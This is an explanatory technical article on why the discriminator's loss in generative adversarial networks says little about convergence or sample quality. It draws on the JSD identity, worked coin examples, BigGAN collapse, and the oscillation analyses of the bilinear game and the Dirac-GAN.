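# Why generative adversarial networks taught that the adversary's loss does not signal convergence

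## What is a generative adversarial network, and what would it mean for its training to converge?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One, the generator, turns random numbers into artificial samples, usually images. The other, the discriminator, receives real and artificial samples and estimates the probability that each is real. Training pushes the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to produce samples that the discriminator rates as likely to be real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method.

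For several years GANs were the leading way to produce realistic images, but they no longer are. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image step by step and need no opponent, are more stable to train and, according to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), soon overtook GANs on both quality and diversity. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls GANs "no longer the frontier paradigm", though industry still uses them where speed matters, because a GAN makes an image in a single pass. GAN research is now mostly of historical interest, as a record of years spent on the difficult problem of telling whether training is going well when two networks train against each other.

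Most people learn to read training curves on supervised tasks, where a network learns from examples with known answers. The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and practitioners compute it both on the training examples and on held-out examples that the network never trains on. Google's *Overfitting*, a page of its machine-learning course, teaches students to watch for the point where the two curves diverge. The course documentation of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, treats levelling curves as a sign that the model has learned and is ready to use. These habits are sound because the held-out examples and their answers stay the same, so a held-out loss of 0.2 today is better than one of 0.3 yesterday.

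In a GAN, the generator's and discriminator's losses each depend on how good the other network currently is, so the test each one faces changes at every training step. In *Hands-On Convolutional Neural Networks with TensorFlow*, Zafar, Tzanidou and colleagues (2018) warn that you cannot simply wait for the loss to drop, as you would with a classifier, and that a falling loss does not necessarily mean the model is training.

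### How the two networks train

The generator G takes a vector z of random numbers drawn from a simple distribution and outputs a sample G(z). Because z is random, G defines a probability distribution over samples, written p_g. The real data follow another distribution, p_data, known only through a finite set of examples. The discriminator D takes a sample x and outputs D(x), the estimated probability that x came from the real data.

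Each round of training has two halves:

1. With the generator frozen, the algorithm draws a batch of real examples and a batch of generated ones, and nudges the discriminator's parameters so that D rises on the real ones and falls on the generated ones.
2. With the discriminator frozen, the algorithm draws fresh noise and nudges the generator's parameters in whatever direction raises D on the generated samples.

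The generator never receives a real image. It learns about the data only through the discriminator's gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to a sample would raise D.

Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for several discriminator steps per generator step, but used one in their experiments because it took the least computation. Training the discriminator to its optimum in every round would have taken too much computation and, on a finite dataset, led to overfitting. They expected the discriminator to stay near its optimum anyway if the generator changed slowly enough, and much of the theory depends on that condition.

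### What the discriminator's loss measures in theory

A single quantity, the value function, scores both players:

V(G, D) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average, over real examples in the first term and over noise in the second, and the logarithms are natural. The discriminator maximises V and the generator minimises it. V is never positive and reaches 0 only when the discriminator gives 1 to every real sample and 0 to every generated one. Software conventionally minimises a loss, so the discriminator's training loss is −V.

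Now hold the generator fixed and let the discriminator take any value it likes at each x. A given x contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p_data/D = p_g/(1 − D), and rearranging gives the optimal discriminator:

D\*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If a kind of sample is three times as common in the data as in the generator's output, D\* is 0.75 on samples of that kind. In game theory, a best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent, and D\* is the discriminator's best response to G.

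Substituting D\* into V shows what the loss would measure if the discriminator always played its best response. Let m be the average of the two distributions, (p_data + p_g)/2. Then D\* equals ½ · p_data/m, and 1 − D\* equals ½ · p_g/m. The two factors of ½ contribute −2 log 2 between them. What remains is KL(p_data‖m) + KL(p_g‖m), where KL(p‖q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. Half of that sum is by definition the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of difference that runs from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, about 0.693, for distributions with no overlap. Hence

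V(G, D\*) = 2·JSD(p_data, p_g) − 2 log 2

At the ideal endpoint, the generator's samples match the data, the JSD is 0, D\* is 0.5 everywhere, and the discriminator's loss is 2 log 2, about 1.386. This is the highest loss possible for a discriminator that plays its best response. A loss near zero would mean that it separates real from generated samples perfectly, which is the worst case for the generator. So even in the idealised theory, the discriminator's loss rises as the generator improves, whereas in supervised learning a falling loss is read as progress. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, give the same identity relating the loss to the JSD. They add that it suggests training the discriminator close to its optimum before each generator step, but that this does not work in practice.

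A coin makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose the data come from a fair coin, with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) for heads and tails, and the generator produces heads 90% of the time, (0.9, 0.1). On heads, D\* is 0.5/1.4, or 0.357. On tails it is 0.5/0.6, or 0.833, since a tail probably came from the real coin. Then

V = 0.5 log 0.357 + 0.5 log 0.833 + 0.9 log 0.643 + 0.1 log 0.167 ≈ −1.183

and the JSD is (1.386 − 1.183)/2, about 0.102. The same calculation for other generators gives:

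| Generator (heads, tails) | D\* (heads, tails) | JSD | Discriminator's loss at D\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.0) | (0.333, 1.000) | 0.216 | 0.955 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.357, 0.833) | 0.102 | 1.183 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.417, 0.625) | 0.021 | 1.344 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.500, 0.500) | 0 | 1.386 |

Comparing such numbers with a real training log can be confusing because some definitions of the discriminator's loss halve the sum of its two terms and others don't. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) defines the loss as −½V, which puts the endpoint at 0.693. The pix2pix tutorial for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, also gives 0.69 as the reference point, but its code adds the two terms without halving them, so a discriminator that always outputs 0.5 would score 1.386.

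The generator also usually trains on a different loss from the one in the formula. Early in training, the discriminator classifies generated samples as fake with near certainty, which leaves log(1 − D(G(z))) almost flat and gives the generator very little gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead. This "non-saturating" loss keeps the same fixed point and gives stronger gradients early on, but the generator's and discriminator's losses no longer sum to zero.

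### Equilibrium and mode collapse

The natural stopping point when minimising a loss is a minimum. In a two-player game, it is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own.

In the coin game, a fair generator facing a discriminator that always outputs 0.5 is an equilibrium. The discriminator cannot improve, because the two coins are identical, and the generator cannot change V at all, because its opponent ignores what it produces. Swap in the generator that gives 90% heads and keep the indifferent discriminator. The generator still has nothing to gain, but the discriminator can now cut its loss from 1.386 to 1.183 by switching to D\*, so the pair is not at equilibrium. (The duality gap, a later proposal for tracking GAN training, turns this kind of unclaimed gain into a number.)

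If the discriminator is fixed at (0.357, 0.833), the generator's best response is to produce tails every time, which lowers V from −1.183 to −2.398. This is a small example of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample found in the data. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 of a "Helvetica scenario", in which a generator that is trained too much without updating the discriminator maps many different noise vectors to the same output.

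Goodfellow later explained collapse by the order in which the two networks respond to each other. A generator that minimises V after the discriminator has responded ends up matching the data. If the generator instead responds to a fixed discriminator, its best choice is to send every noise vector to the one point that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Gradient descent on both networks does not clearly favour either order. People hope for the first, but the result is often closer to the second. Goodfellow says that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, such as a generator whose images share one colour scheme or show the same dog from several angles. He also reproduces a toy experiment by Metz and colleagues on data with several separate clusters, in which the generator produced one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to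 reject the current one.

### Three meanings of "converged"

When someone reports that a GAN has converged, they may mean that the loss curve is flat, that the parameters are at an equilibrium, or that the samples match the data. Only the first can be read from a plot of the loss. Checking for equilibrium requires finding out how much each network could gain by changing while the other stays fixed, which a logged loss does not show. The match between samples and data is the goal of training, and it has to be measured separately. Even in the original paper, Goodfellow and colleagues measured it without using V. They fitted a smooth density to the generator's samples and calculated how probable it made held-out test data, a method they admitted had fairly high variance and worked poorly in high dimensions.

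In supervised learning, people rarely need to separate these meanings, because the held-out loss itself measures quality on the task, and when it levels off, more of the same training usually gains little. For GANs, Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's distribution converges to the data distribution under strong conditions: both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and the updates act directly on the generator's distribution, p_g. Real training instead adjusts the parameters of a network of fixed size, typically after one discriminator step. Their 2014 paper acknowledged this gap and justified the approach by the good performance of neural networks elsewhere. Goodfellow's tutorial for a late 2016 conference still reported no theoretical argument that GAN training should or should not converge. *Improved Techniques for Training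 GANs* (2016) attributes the difficulty to gradient descent, which looks for a low value of a cost function rather than the Nash equilibrium of a game.

The coin example shows that training can converge in one sense but not another. Suppose the discriminator is so limited that it must give heads and tails the same score. Its best choice is 0.5 whatever the generator does. The loss then stays at 1.386 and neither network can do better by changing, so the two are at equilibrium even if the generator still produces 90% heads.

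A generator can also produce good samples when training has not settled. Google's course page *GAN Training* describes convergence as often fleeting. As the generator improves, the discriminator's accuracy falls towards 50% and its feedback becomes less informative. If training continues after that feedback has become effectively random, the generator's quality may fall again. On this account, someone who waits for the loss curves to level off, as they would in supervised learning, could lose the best generator of the run.

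### The same structure in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model in training, for instance a language model that answers questions. A grader is a learned model that scores the policy's outputs, and that score is the reward, which training adjusts the policy to increase. If the grader also keeps learning during the run, the policy corresponds to the generator and the grader to the discriminator. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this setup. A discriminator learns to score a teacher model's responses above those of a student model, and the student trains on the score as its reward. The method needs reinforcement learning because text consists of discrete words, so gradients cannot flow from the discriminator back through the sampled answer, an obstacle that Goodfellow had listed as an open problem for GANs. *Persistent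 Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explicitly identifies the teacher's responses with the real samples and the student with the generator. As *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts, Finn and colleagues showed in 2016 that one standard way of inferring a reward from expert demonstrations is equivalent to training a GAN with a specially structured discriminator. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025), by contrast, the grader receives its own reward for correctly detecting errors in the policy's reasoning, so there is no reason to expect its ideal loss to be 1.386, even though the policy keeps changing as a generator does.

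## Why does discriminator loss say so little about sample quality?

If the discriminator stayed close to its best response throughout training, its loss could be used to estimate the JSD between the generator's samples and the data at each step, as JSD = ½V + log 2. In *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou plotted this estimate for three GANs as they learned to generate 64-by-64-pixel pictures of bedrooms. A useful estimate would have started high and fallen towards 0 as the pictures improved.

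The strongest of the three was a DCGAN, which builds both networks from convolutional layers. Its pictures improved during training, but the estimate stayed level or rose, and was often very close to its maximum, log 2. The estimate also rose with a cruder, fully connected generator. When both networks were fully connected, it went up and down regardless of how the pictures looked. Plots of the generator's loss led to the same conclusions.

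Arjovsky and colleagues used only one dataset, smoothed the curves and judged the pictures by eye, so their plots don't show how weak the correlation is in general. But the DCGAN run is a clear counterexample to the usual assumption that the loss improves as the samples do, because the pictures improved while the estimate stayed near its worst possible value.

### The loss also depends on how good the discriminator is

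The identity with the JSD holds only for the optimal discriminator, D\*. Any other discriminator reaches a lower V, so ½V + log 2, computed with the run's discriminator, is only a lower bound on the JSD.

Comparing D with D\* at each sample x shows how far below the JSD the estimate lies. The discriminator's loss splits into

loss = 2 log 2 − 2·JSD(p_data, p_g) + shortfall

where the shortfall is twice the average, over an equal mix of real and generated samples, of the KL divergence from the prediction D\*(x) to the prediction D(x). It is zero only if D agrees with D\* on everything that either distribution produces. The JSD term depends on the generator alone, and the shortfall grows as the discriminator falls behind. A training log records only the total.

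The coin from the previous section, with real flips that are half heads and half tails, shows what this does to the readings:

| Generator (heads, tails) | D (heads, tails) | JSD | Shortfall | Discriminator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.500, 0.500), optimal | 0 | 0 | 1.386 |
| (1.0, 0.0) | (0.500, 0.500), lazy | 0.216 | 0.431 | 1.386 |
| (1.0, 0.0) | (0.333, 1.000), optimal | 0.216 | 0 | 0.955 |
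| (0.0, 1.0) | (0.357, 0.833), out of date | 0.216 | 1.443 | 2.398 |

V is −1.386 both when a perfect generator faces an optimal discriminator and when a generator that never produces tails faces a lazy discriminator, one that always outputs 1/2. The last row is the earlier example of mode collapse, in which the generator has switched to tails against a fixed discriminator. The estimate of the JSD there is 0.693 − 1.199 = −0.506. This is still a correct lower bound, but it is useless because the JSD can never be negative.

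In a real training run, the generator and discriminator both change at every step. If the generator improves but the discriminator improves faster, the discriminator's loss falls even though the samples are getting better. If the discriminator gets worse, its loss rises, just as it would if the generator had improved.

The bound does not explain the DCGAN curve, however. The estimate there was a lower bound close to log 2, the JSD's maximum, so it could be only slightly below the true value. The discriminator must have been nearly optimal, at least on the images it trained on, and the JSD must have stayed near its maximum while the generated bedroom images got better.

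### Why a discriminator can separate good samples perfectly

Arjovsky and Bottou had already found something similar in a more controlled experiment. They trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the dataset), then froze each generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch against it. Each time, the discriminator's error fell rapidly towards zero and its accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates. This happened even with the 25-epoch generator, whose samples they describe as remarkably good. Memorising the real images is an unlikely explanation, since 50 batches cover only a small part of a typical dataset.

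Their explanation concerns the supports of the two distributions, the sets of samples each can produce. A 64-by-64 colour picture has 12,288 numbers. A generator that makes such pictures from 100 random numbers can vary them in at most 100 independent ways, so its output lies on a very thin surface within the space of all possible pictures. There is good evidence that natural images also lie close to a thin surface, since most pixel settings look like noise.

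Two thin surfaces in a large space almost never coincide. Two curves on paper may cross, but normally only at isolated points, and a random point on one curve has zero probability of being a crossing. Arjovsky and Bottou prove the equivalent for higher-dimensional surfaces. Even if two such surfaces lined up along some stretch, an arbitrarily small random shift of each would end the alignment with probability 1.

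Several results follow for supports that are disjoint, or that lie on thin surfaces without lining up:

- Some discriminator outputs 1 on real samples and 0 on generated ones with probability 1, so its loss is zero.
- That discriminator is flat around almost every sample, so a small change to a generated picture does not change its output.
- The JSD is exactly log 2 and the KL divergence is infinite in both directions, no matter how close together the surfaces are.

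*Wasserstein GAN* gives a simple example. The real data are spread evenly along a vertical line segment at horizontal position 0, and the generator produces the same segment at horizontal position θ, its only learnable parameter. Whether θ is 1 or 0.001, a discriminator can identify every generated sample by its horizontal coordinate. In both cases the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is log 2 and an optimal discriminator has a loss of 0. The JSD drops to 0 and the loss rises to 1.386 only when θ is exactly 0. A generator could therefore move from 1 to 0.001, closing 99.9% of the distance, without any change in the loss. The Wasserstein distance, which the paper proposes to use instead, equals |θ|, so it shrinks steadily as the generator approaches the data.

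This undermines the advice to train the discriminator to its optimum so that its loss becomes meaningful. Arjovsky and Bottou show that if D is within ε of the perfect discriminator, in both its values and its slopes, then the gradient that reaches the generator through the original loss is smaller than

M·ε / (1 − ε)

where M is a bound on how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters. With ε at 0.01 the gradient is at most about a hundredth of M, and it goes to zero as the discriminator approaches perfection. When they measured it against their frozen DCGANs, the gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator updates. So the loss tracks the JSD only when the discriminator is close to optimal, and at that point the JSD is stuck at its maximum and the generator receives almost no gradient from the original loss.

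### How samples can improve while the loss stays near zero

The DCGAN kept learning despite the vanishing-gradient argument because its generator trained on the non-saturating loss, which uses log D(G(z)). Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) point out in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* that the argument applies only to the original loss. The derivative of log D is the slope of D divided by D. When the discriminator gives a sample a very low probability of being real, both numbers are tiny, but their ratio need not be, so small differences in the discriminator's output can still give the generator a useful gradient.

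Fedus and colleagues ran the parallel-lines example with a non-saturating GAN, and the generator moved onto the data even though the JSD offered it no useful gradient. The gradients did not vanish with five discriminator updates per generator update. The results got worse with 100 updates, and the fit also weakened when they placed the line in a higher-dimensional space. They conclude that a GAN can approach equilibrium without reducing any particular divergence at each step. If so, it isn't surprising that a quantity derived from the JSD fails to track the DCGAN's progress.

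Arjovsky and Bottou are more pessimistic about the non-saturating loss. When they trained a new discriminator against a frozen DCGAN, the gradients from this loss grew larger and noisier the longer the discriminator trained, and applying them made the samples noticeably worse. The two results are compatible because pitting an image generator against a discriminator trained almost to perfection is a much harsher test than pitting a line against a small network that gets five updates at a time. Whether the generator receives useful gradients evidently depends on details of the run that can't be inferred from a loss near zero.

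A discriminator loss near zero accompanied improving bedroom images in 2017, but it can also accompany useless output. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) describes a run in which the discriminator's loss quickly approached zero and the generator produced only coloured plates. Adding an approximate form of R1 regularisation, which penalises steep changes in the discriminator's output around real samples, kept the loss above zero and prevented the collapse.

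### Similar curves for success, collapse and divergence

*On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (Sidheekh, Aimen et al., 2020) compared loss curves from runs whose outcomes were already known. The training data were points in the plane, grouped in Gaussian clusters around a ring, so a plot of the generated points shows whether the generator has learned the distribution. Changing the learning rates and the order of the updates made the same type of GAN converge in one run, collapse onto a few clusters in another and diverge in a third.

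In the run that converged, the discriminator's loss fell, the generator's rose, and both then levelled off. The curves were similar in the run that collapsed and the run that diverged. The diverging run's average losses were somewhat unsteady but much lower than the converging run's, so someone who chose the run with the lowest loss, as is usual in supervised learning, would have picked the worst of the three.

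Sidheekh and colleagues attribute this mainly to each network's changing opponent. The split into JSD and shortfall suggests a more specific reason for the similar shapes. Every run starts with an untrained discriminator, which has a large shortfall. As the discriminator learns to tell the ring from the generator's first outputs, the shortfall shrinks and the loss drops, whatever happens to the generator later.

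The lower loss in the diverging run is also expected. Suppose the ring has eight equally common clusters and the discriminator is optimal. Its loss is 1.386 if the generator matches the ring, 0.392 if the generator reproduces a single cluster perfectly, and 0 if the generated points have drifted away from the ring altogether. This loss would rank the three outcomes correctly, with higher values being better. But in an actual run no one knows how close the discriminator is to optimal, and the shapes of the observed curves did not distinguish the outcomes.

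The comparison comes from one supplementary figure on a small artificial dataset, and Sidheekh and colleagues included it to motivate their own measure. It can't show how often GANs trained on real images produce misleading curves. But the ring is about as easy a problem as a GAN can face, and if the curves are hard to interpret there, they are probably no easier to interpret for photographs.

### Memorised training images

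The discriminator's loss can be low because generated samples differ from real ones, but also because the discriminator recognises individual training images.

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) introduced BigGAN in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. It set a new record for generated pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its discriminator's loss approached zero during training. To find out why, they gave real photographs to discriminators from runs that had not yet collapsed. The discriminators classified more than 98% of the training photographs correctly, but only 50–55% of those in ImageNet's validation set, which was not used for training. Brock and colleagues conclude that the discriminator was memorising the training set.

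The lower bound on the JSD assumes that the real samples are fresh draws from p_data. A discriminator that sees the same photographs many times can reduce its loss by memorizing them, and the logged V then reflects the difference between the generator's output and the training set, not p_data. For BigGAN, the estimate of the JSD could therefore be too high as well as too low. Computing the loss on held-out images would reveal the problem, but GAN logs usually show only the loss on training images.

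The figure of 50–55% is itself odd, as a forum thread titled *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?* discusses. Every photograph in the validation set is real, so the discriminator should have rejected nearly all of them if it accepted only what it had memorised, or accepted nearly all of them if it had learned what photographs look like. The thread's author suggests that the network behaves more or less arbitrarily on anything outside the training photographs and the generator's output, but no one in the thread tested this.

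The discriminator's memorisation did no obvious harm to BigGAN's pictures. The generator had not copied the training images, since even those most similar to its samples were visibly different. Brock and colleagues regard memorisation as consistent with the discriminator's job, which is to give the generator a useful signal, not to generalise.

In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained the same GAN on subsets of different sizes from a collection of face photographs. They measured picture quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses a fixed, separately trained network to compare real and generated pictures and is lower for better pictures. All the runs began similarly, but then the FID started to rise, which means the pictures got worse. This happened earlier when there was less data.

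Over the same period the discriminator grew more confident. Its outputs for real and generated faces overlapped at first but drifted apart, and FID began to worsen at about the point where most of the overlap had gone. Greater confidence on the training images lowers the loss, so the loss was falling while the faces deteriorated. The discriminator's accuracy on held-out faces also dropped, as it scored them more and more like generated ones.

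Karras and colleagues turned this last observation into a measure of overfitting:

r_v = (average D on training images − average D on held-out images) / (average D on training images − average D on generated images)

D is the discriminator's raw output, before conversion to a probability. If that output averages 4 on training faces, −4 on generated faces and −2 on held-out faces, r_v is 6/8, or 0.75. An r_v of 0 means the discriminator scores held-out images the same as training images on average, and an r_v of 1 means it scores them the same as generated images.

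Small datasets leave few images to hold out, so they preferred a second measure, the average sign of the discriminator's output on training images. They used it to control how often the training procedure distorted images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, before showing them to the discriminator. The target was 0.6, which means positive outputs on 80% of the training images. When the measure rose above the target, the procedure distorted images more often. They report that training then converged at every dataset size, although with 2,000 images the distortions eventually became so frequent that the FID got worse again.

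A discriminator's outputs can still be informative. Karras and colleagues found them useful when they looked at training, held-out and generated images separately, whereas the loss adds together the results for training and generated images and leaves out the held-out ones.

### Collapse and the sudden jump in loss

BigGAN's training runs usually ended in collapse, with sample quality falling from its best to its worst within a few hundred updates. In one typical run, this happened after about 200,000 updates. The discriminator's loss, which had been approaching zero, jumped at the same time.

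In the idealised theory a rising loss means a better generator, so the jump needs a different explanation. Brock and colleagues looked for one by going back to a point shortly before collapse and freezing one network at a time:

- With the generator frozen, the discriminator remained stable and its loss slowly fell towards zero.
- With the discriminator frozen, the generator collapsed immediately and the discriminator's loss rose above 300, compared with a normal range of 0 to 3.

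I find no better demonstration than the first of these that the loss can move independently of sample quality.

The loss fell even though the frozen generator's pictures could not change. The second experiment resembles the last row of the coin table, on a far larger scale. A generator facing an out-of-date discriminator can move to whatever that discriminator wrongly classifies as real. The loss then climbs because the discriminator is failing, even though the pictures are worthless.

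BigGAN uses a hinge loss, which differs from −V but can be read similarly. The loss is zero for a sample that the discriminator classifies correctly by a sufficient margin, and it grows the further a sample falls short of that margin. A discriminator that is undecided about every sample has a loss of 2, so a loss of 300 means that it is making confident and extreme mistakes.

A sudden jump is therefore a useful warning sign. It is easy to detect automatically, and in these runs it coincided with a failure. Brock and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout training and reported results from the ones just before collapse.

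The jump comes with little or no warning, though. They monitored many statistics of the weights, gradients and losses to find one that would predict collapse. The most informative were the largest singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a layer can stretch its input. In some of the generator's layers these grew throughout training and exploded at collapse, but collapse did not occur at a consistent threshold.

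A run without a jump in discriminator loss isn't necessarily going well either. Adding a strong R1 penalty to the discriminator prevented collapse, but it cut the Inception Score, a measure of picture quality based on a pretrained classifier, by 45%. The stable run never scored above 55, while comparable runs reached about 99 before they collapsed. Brock and colleagues got better pictures by letting runs collapse late in training and keeping a checkpoint from before the collapse.

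### When the discriminator does no better than chance

A discriminator can be stuck at chance even when training hasn't reached the theoretical endpoint. The lazy discriminator in the coin table shows one way this can happen. It can also happen another way, even when the discriminator is trained as well as possible.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, consider a generator that has stored m randomly chosen real images and can produce nothing else. They ask how large m must be before a discriminator with p parameters can no longer tell its output from the full distribution. With high probability, the best such discriminator gains less than ε over random guessing, as measured by the training objective, once

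m ≥ c·p·Δ²·log(L·L_φ·p/ε) / ε²

Here c is a constant, Δ limits the size of the terms in the objective (which requires a bounded version of the logarithm), and L and L_φ limit how quickly the discriminator and the objective can change. Ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor, m must be about p/ε².

As in an opinion poll, a discriminator's average result on m random images is usually close to its average over the whole distribution, and the probability of a misleading sample shrinks exponentially with m·ε². A finite list, with a length roughly exponential in p, contains a close approximation to every discriminator that a network with p parameters can represent. When m is well above p/ε², the two averages are likely to be close for every discriminator on the list, so none of them can detect that the generator has only m images. Giving the discriminator more real images does not help, because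 the limit comes from its number of parameters.

A discriminator with unlimited capacity would give the opposite result for the same generator. If the real distribution is continuous, a new real image has zero probability of exactly matching one of the m stored images, so the JSD is log 2 and the optimal loss is 0. With the generator unchanged, the best discriminator with p parameters has a loss of at least 1.386 − ε.

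The bound is less alarming for a discriminator of realistic size. BigGAN's discriminator for 128-by-128-pixel images has 88 million parameters. With ε at 0.1, p/ε² is 8.8 billion images, about thirty times the 292 million in the largest dataset that Brock and colleagues used. No one would notice repetition in a generator with that many different outputs. The theorem shows that a discriminator at chance does not imply a generator that covers the whole distribution, but it does not predict how narrow a trained generator will be. Arora and Zhang (2017) tested that separately in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* by estimating the number of distinct outputs, and found evidence that well-known GANs learn distributions with fairly small support.

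Arora and colleagues' theorem shows that a generator with limited support can fool every discriminator of a given size, but the frozen DCGANs were evidently not such generators, since a new discriminator separated their samples from real images within 50 updates. This suggests that when a discriminator performs at chance in practice, poor training is often a likelier explanation than a limit on its capacity. Freezing the generator and training a new discriminator would help distinguish the two explanations.

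### What each reading allows one to infer

For the standard loss, the lower bound can be written as

JSD ≥ log 2 − loss/2

provided that the loss is an average over fresh real and generated samples. How much one can infer depends on where the loss lies.

A low loss means that the current discriminator can separate the generator's samples from the real images it is tested on. On held-out images, a loss of 0.1 implies a JSD of at least 0.643, so the two distributions barely overlap. The samples may still look good, because a tiny but consistent difference is enough to separate them from real images. On training images, a low loss doesn't even show that the distributions differ, because the discriminator may have memorised the images.

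A discriminator loss at chance level (1.386) implies only that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at least 0, which is always true. The generator may match the data, or the discriminator may be undertrained or lack the capacity to detect what is missing from the samples.

A sudden jump in discriminator loss shows that the balance between the networks has changed abruptly. It is a good reason to check the samples and return to an earlier checkpoint if they have collapsed. But a generator that loses variety gradually, or was poor from the start, may not cause a jump. If the loss stays above 1.386, the discriminator is certainly not optimal against the current generator, because it would get a lower loss by outputting 0.5 every time.

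## Does a flat or oscillating loss show whether the two networks have settled?

In supervised learning, gradient descent lowers the loss if the steps are small enough. Goodfellow points out that with two opponents, an update that lowers one player's loss may raise the other's, and the two can keep undoing each other's progress without reaching a useful solution.

### A game with two numbers

An exercise in Goodfellow's tutorial reduces the problem to two numbers. One player chooses x to minimize the product xy, while the other chooses y to maximize it. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), where neither player can change the product alone.

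The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, then

x_new = x − ηy

y_new = y + ηx

Squaring both lines and adding them gives

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

So every step takes the players further from the equilibrium, wherever they are. With η at 0.1 the distance grows by a factor of √1.01 per step, or about half a percent. From a start at (0.5, 0), the run goes as follows:

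| Step | x | y | Distance from equilibrium | Value xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.50 | 0.000 |
| 8 | 0.363 | 0.372 | 0.52 | 0.135 |
| 16 | −0.013 | 0.541 | 0.54 | −0.007 |
| 63 | 0.684 | −0.003 | 0.68 | −0.002 |
| 100 | −0.704 | −0.424 | 0.82 | 0.299 |

The value xy swings around 0, its value at equilibrium. It returns to 0 about every 16 steps because xy is zero whenever x or y is. At step 63 the value is −0.002, so someone watching only the value might think the game had nearly reached equilibrium.

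Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it, and with infinitely small steps the players circle forever at a constant distance. Having the players take turns, as they usually do in GAN training, helps only a little. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) prove in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that alternating players stay within a bounded region but never converge. In the example above, their distance from the equilibrium would stay between 0.49 and 0.51 indefinitely. Averaging the value over 31 rounds, about one full swing, would produce an almost flat curve close to zero while both players were still moving.

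Gidel and colleagues also describe methods that converge. One averages all the positions the alternating players have visited. Another, extrapolation, has each player take a trial step, compute the gradient there and apply it from its original position. This multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴ at each step, so the players in the example would be 0.30 from the equilibrium after 100 steps. Their value would swing around zero too, so swings occur whether the players are approaching the equilibrium, circling it or moving away.

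The size of the swings distinguishes these cases here, because their peaks are about half the squared distance from the equilibrium. Such a clean relationship is unlikely in a GAN, where the loss depends on millions of parameters and on random batches of data.

### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, built a GAN with only two parameters to study the same behaviour. All the real data lie at the point 0. The generator always produces the point θ. The discriminator gives a sample x the raw score ψx, which the logistic function converts into a probability of being real. They call it the Dirac-GAN, after the name for a distribution concentrated on one point. With the standard value function, the discriminator's loss is

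log 2 + log(1 + e^(ψθ))

At the only equilibrium, θ and ψ are both 0 and the loss is 1.386.

Suppose training starts with θ at 1 and ψ at 0. The generated point is to the right of the data, so the discriminator learns to score points on the left more highly, and its slope ψ becomes negative. This moves the generator left, towards the data. The slope keeps getting steeper while θ is positive, so it is steepest when the generator reaches the data, and the generator overshoots. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and the same thing happens from the other side.

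Mescheder and colleagues prove that θ² + ψ² stays constant when the steps are infinitely small, and that it grows with simultaneous steps of any finite size. With alternating steps, they observed stable cycles.

On a circle of radius 1, the product ψθ varies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the loss between 1.167 and 1.667. The loss passes through 1.386 four times per lap, twice when the generator is exactly on the data and twice when it is farthest from it.

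This happens because nothing flattens the discriminator. When the generator matches the data perfectly (θ = 0), the loss doesn't depend on the discriminator's slope ψ. A nonzero slope therefore stays unchanged at that point and pushes the generator away from the data.

How far this applies to real GANs depends on the data and the loss function. Mescheder and colleagues note that Nagarajan and Kolter had already proved local convergence, meaning convergence from a start close enough to the equilibrium, for distributions that fill the space around them. That result does not cover the Dirac-GAN, whose data occupy a single point. Natural images probably resemble the Dirac-GAN in this respect, since they seem to lie close to a thin surface. With the non-saturating loss and infinitely small steps, the Dirac-GAN does converge, but extremely slowly.

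### How a gradient penalty restores convergence

Mescheder and colleagues' remedy is the R1 penalty on the discriminator's slope at the real data:

R1 = (γ/2) · E[‖∇D(x)‖²]

where the average is over real samples, D is the raw score and γ sets the strength. In the Dirac-GAN this is simply γψ²/2. It pulls ψ towards 0 at all times, so θ² + ψ² now shrinks whenever ψ is not 0, and the circle becomes an inward spiral.

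If γ is below 1, the two parameters still rotate around the equilibrium as they approach it. When γ is 0.1, their distance from it roughly halves with each lap. If γ is 1 or more, they approach it without rotating. A GAN can therefore oscillate for a long time while converging.

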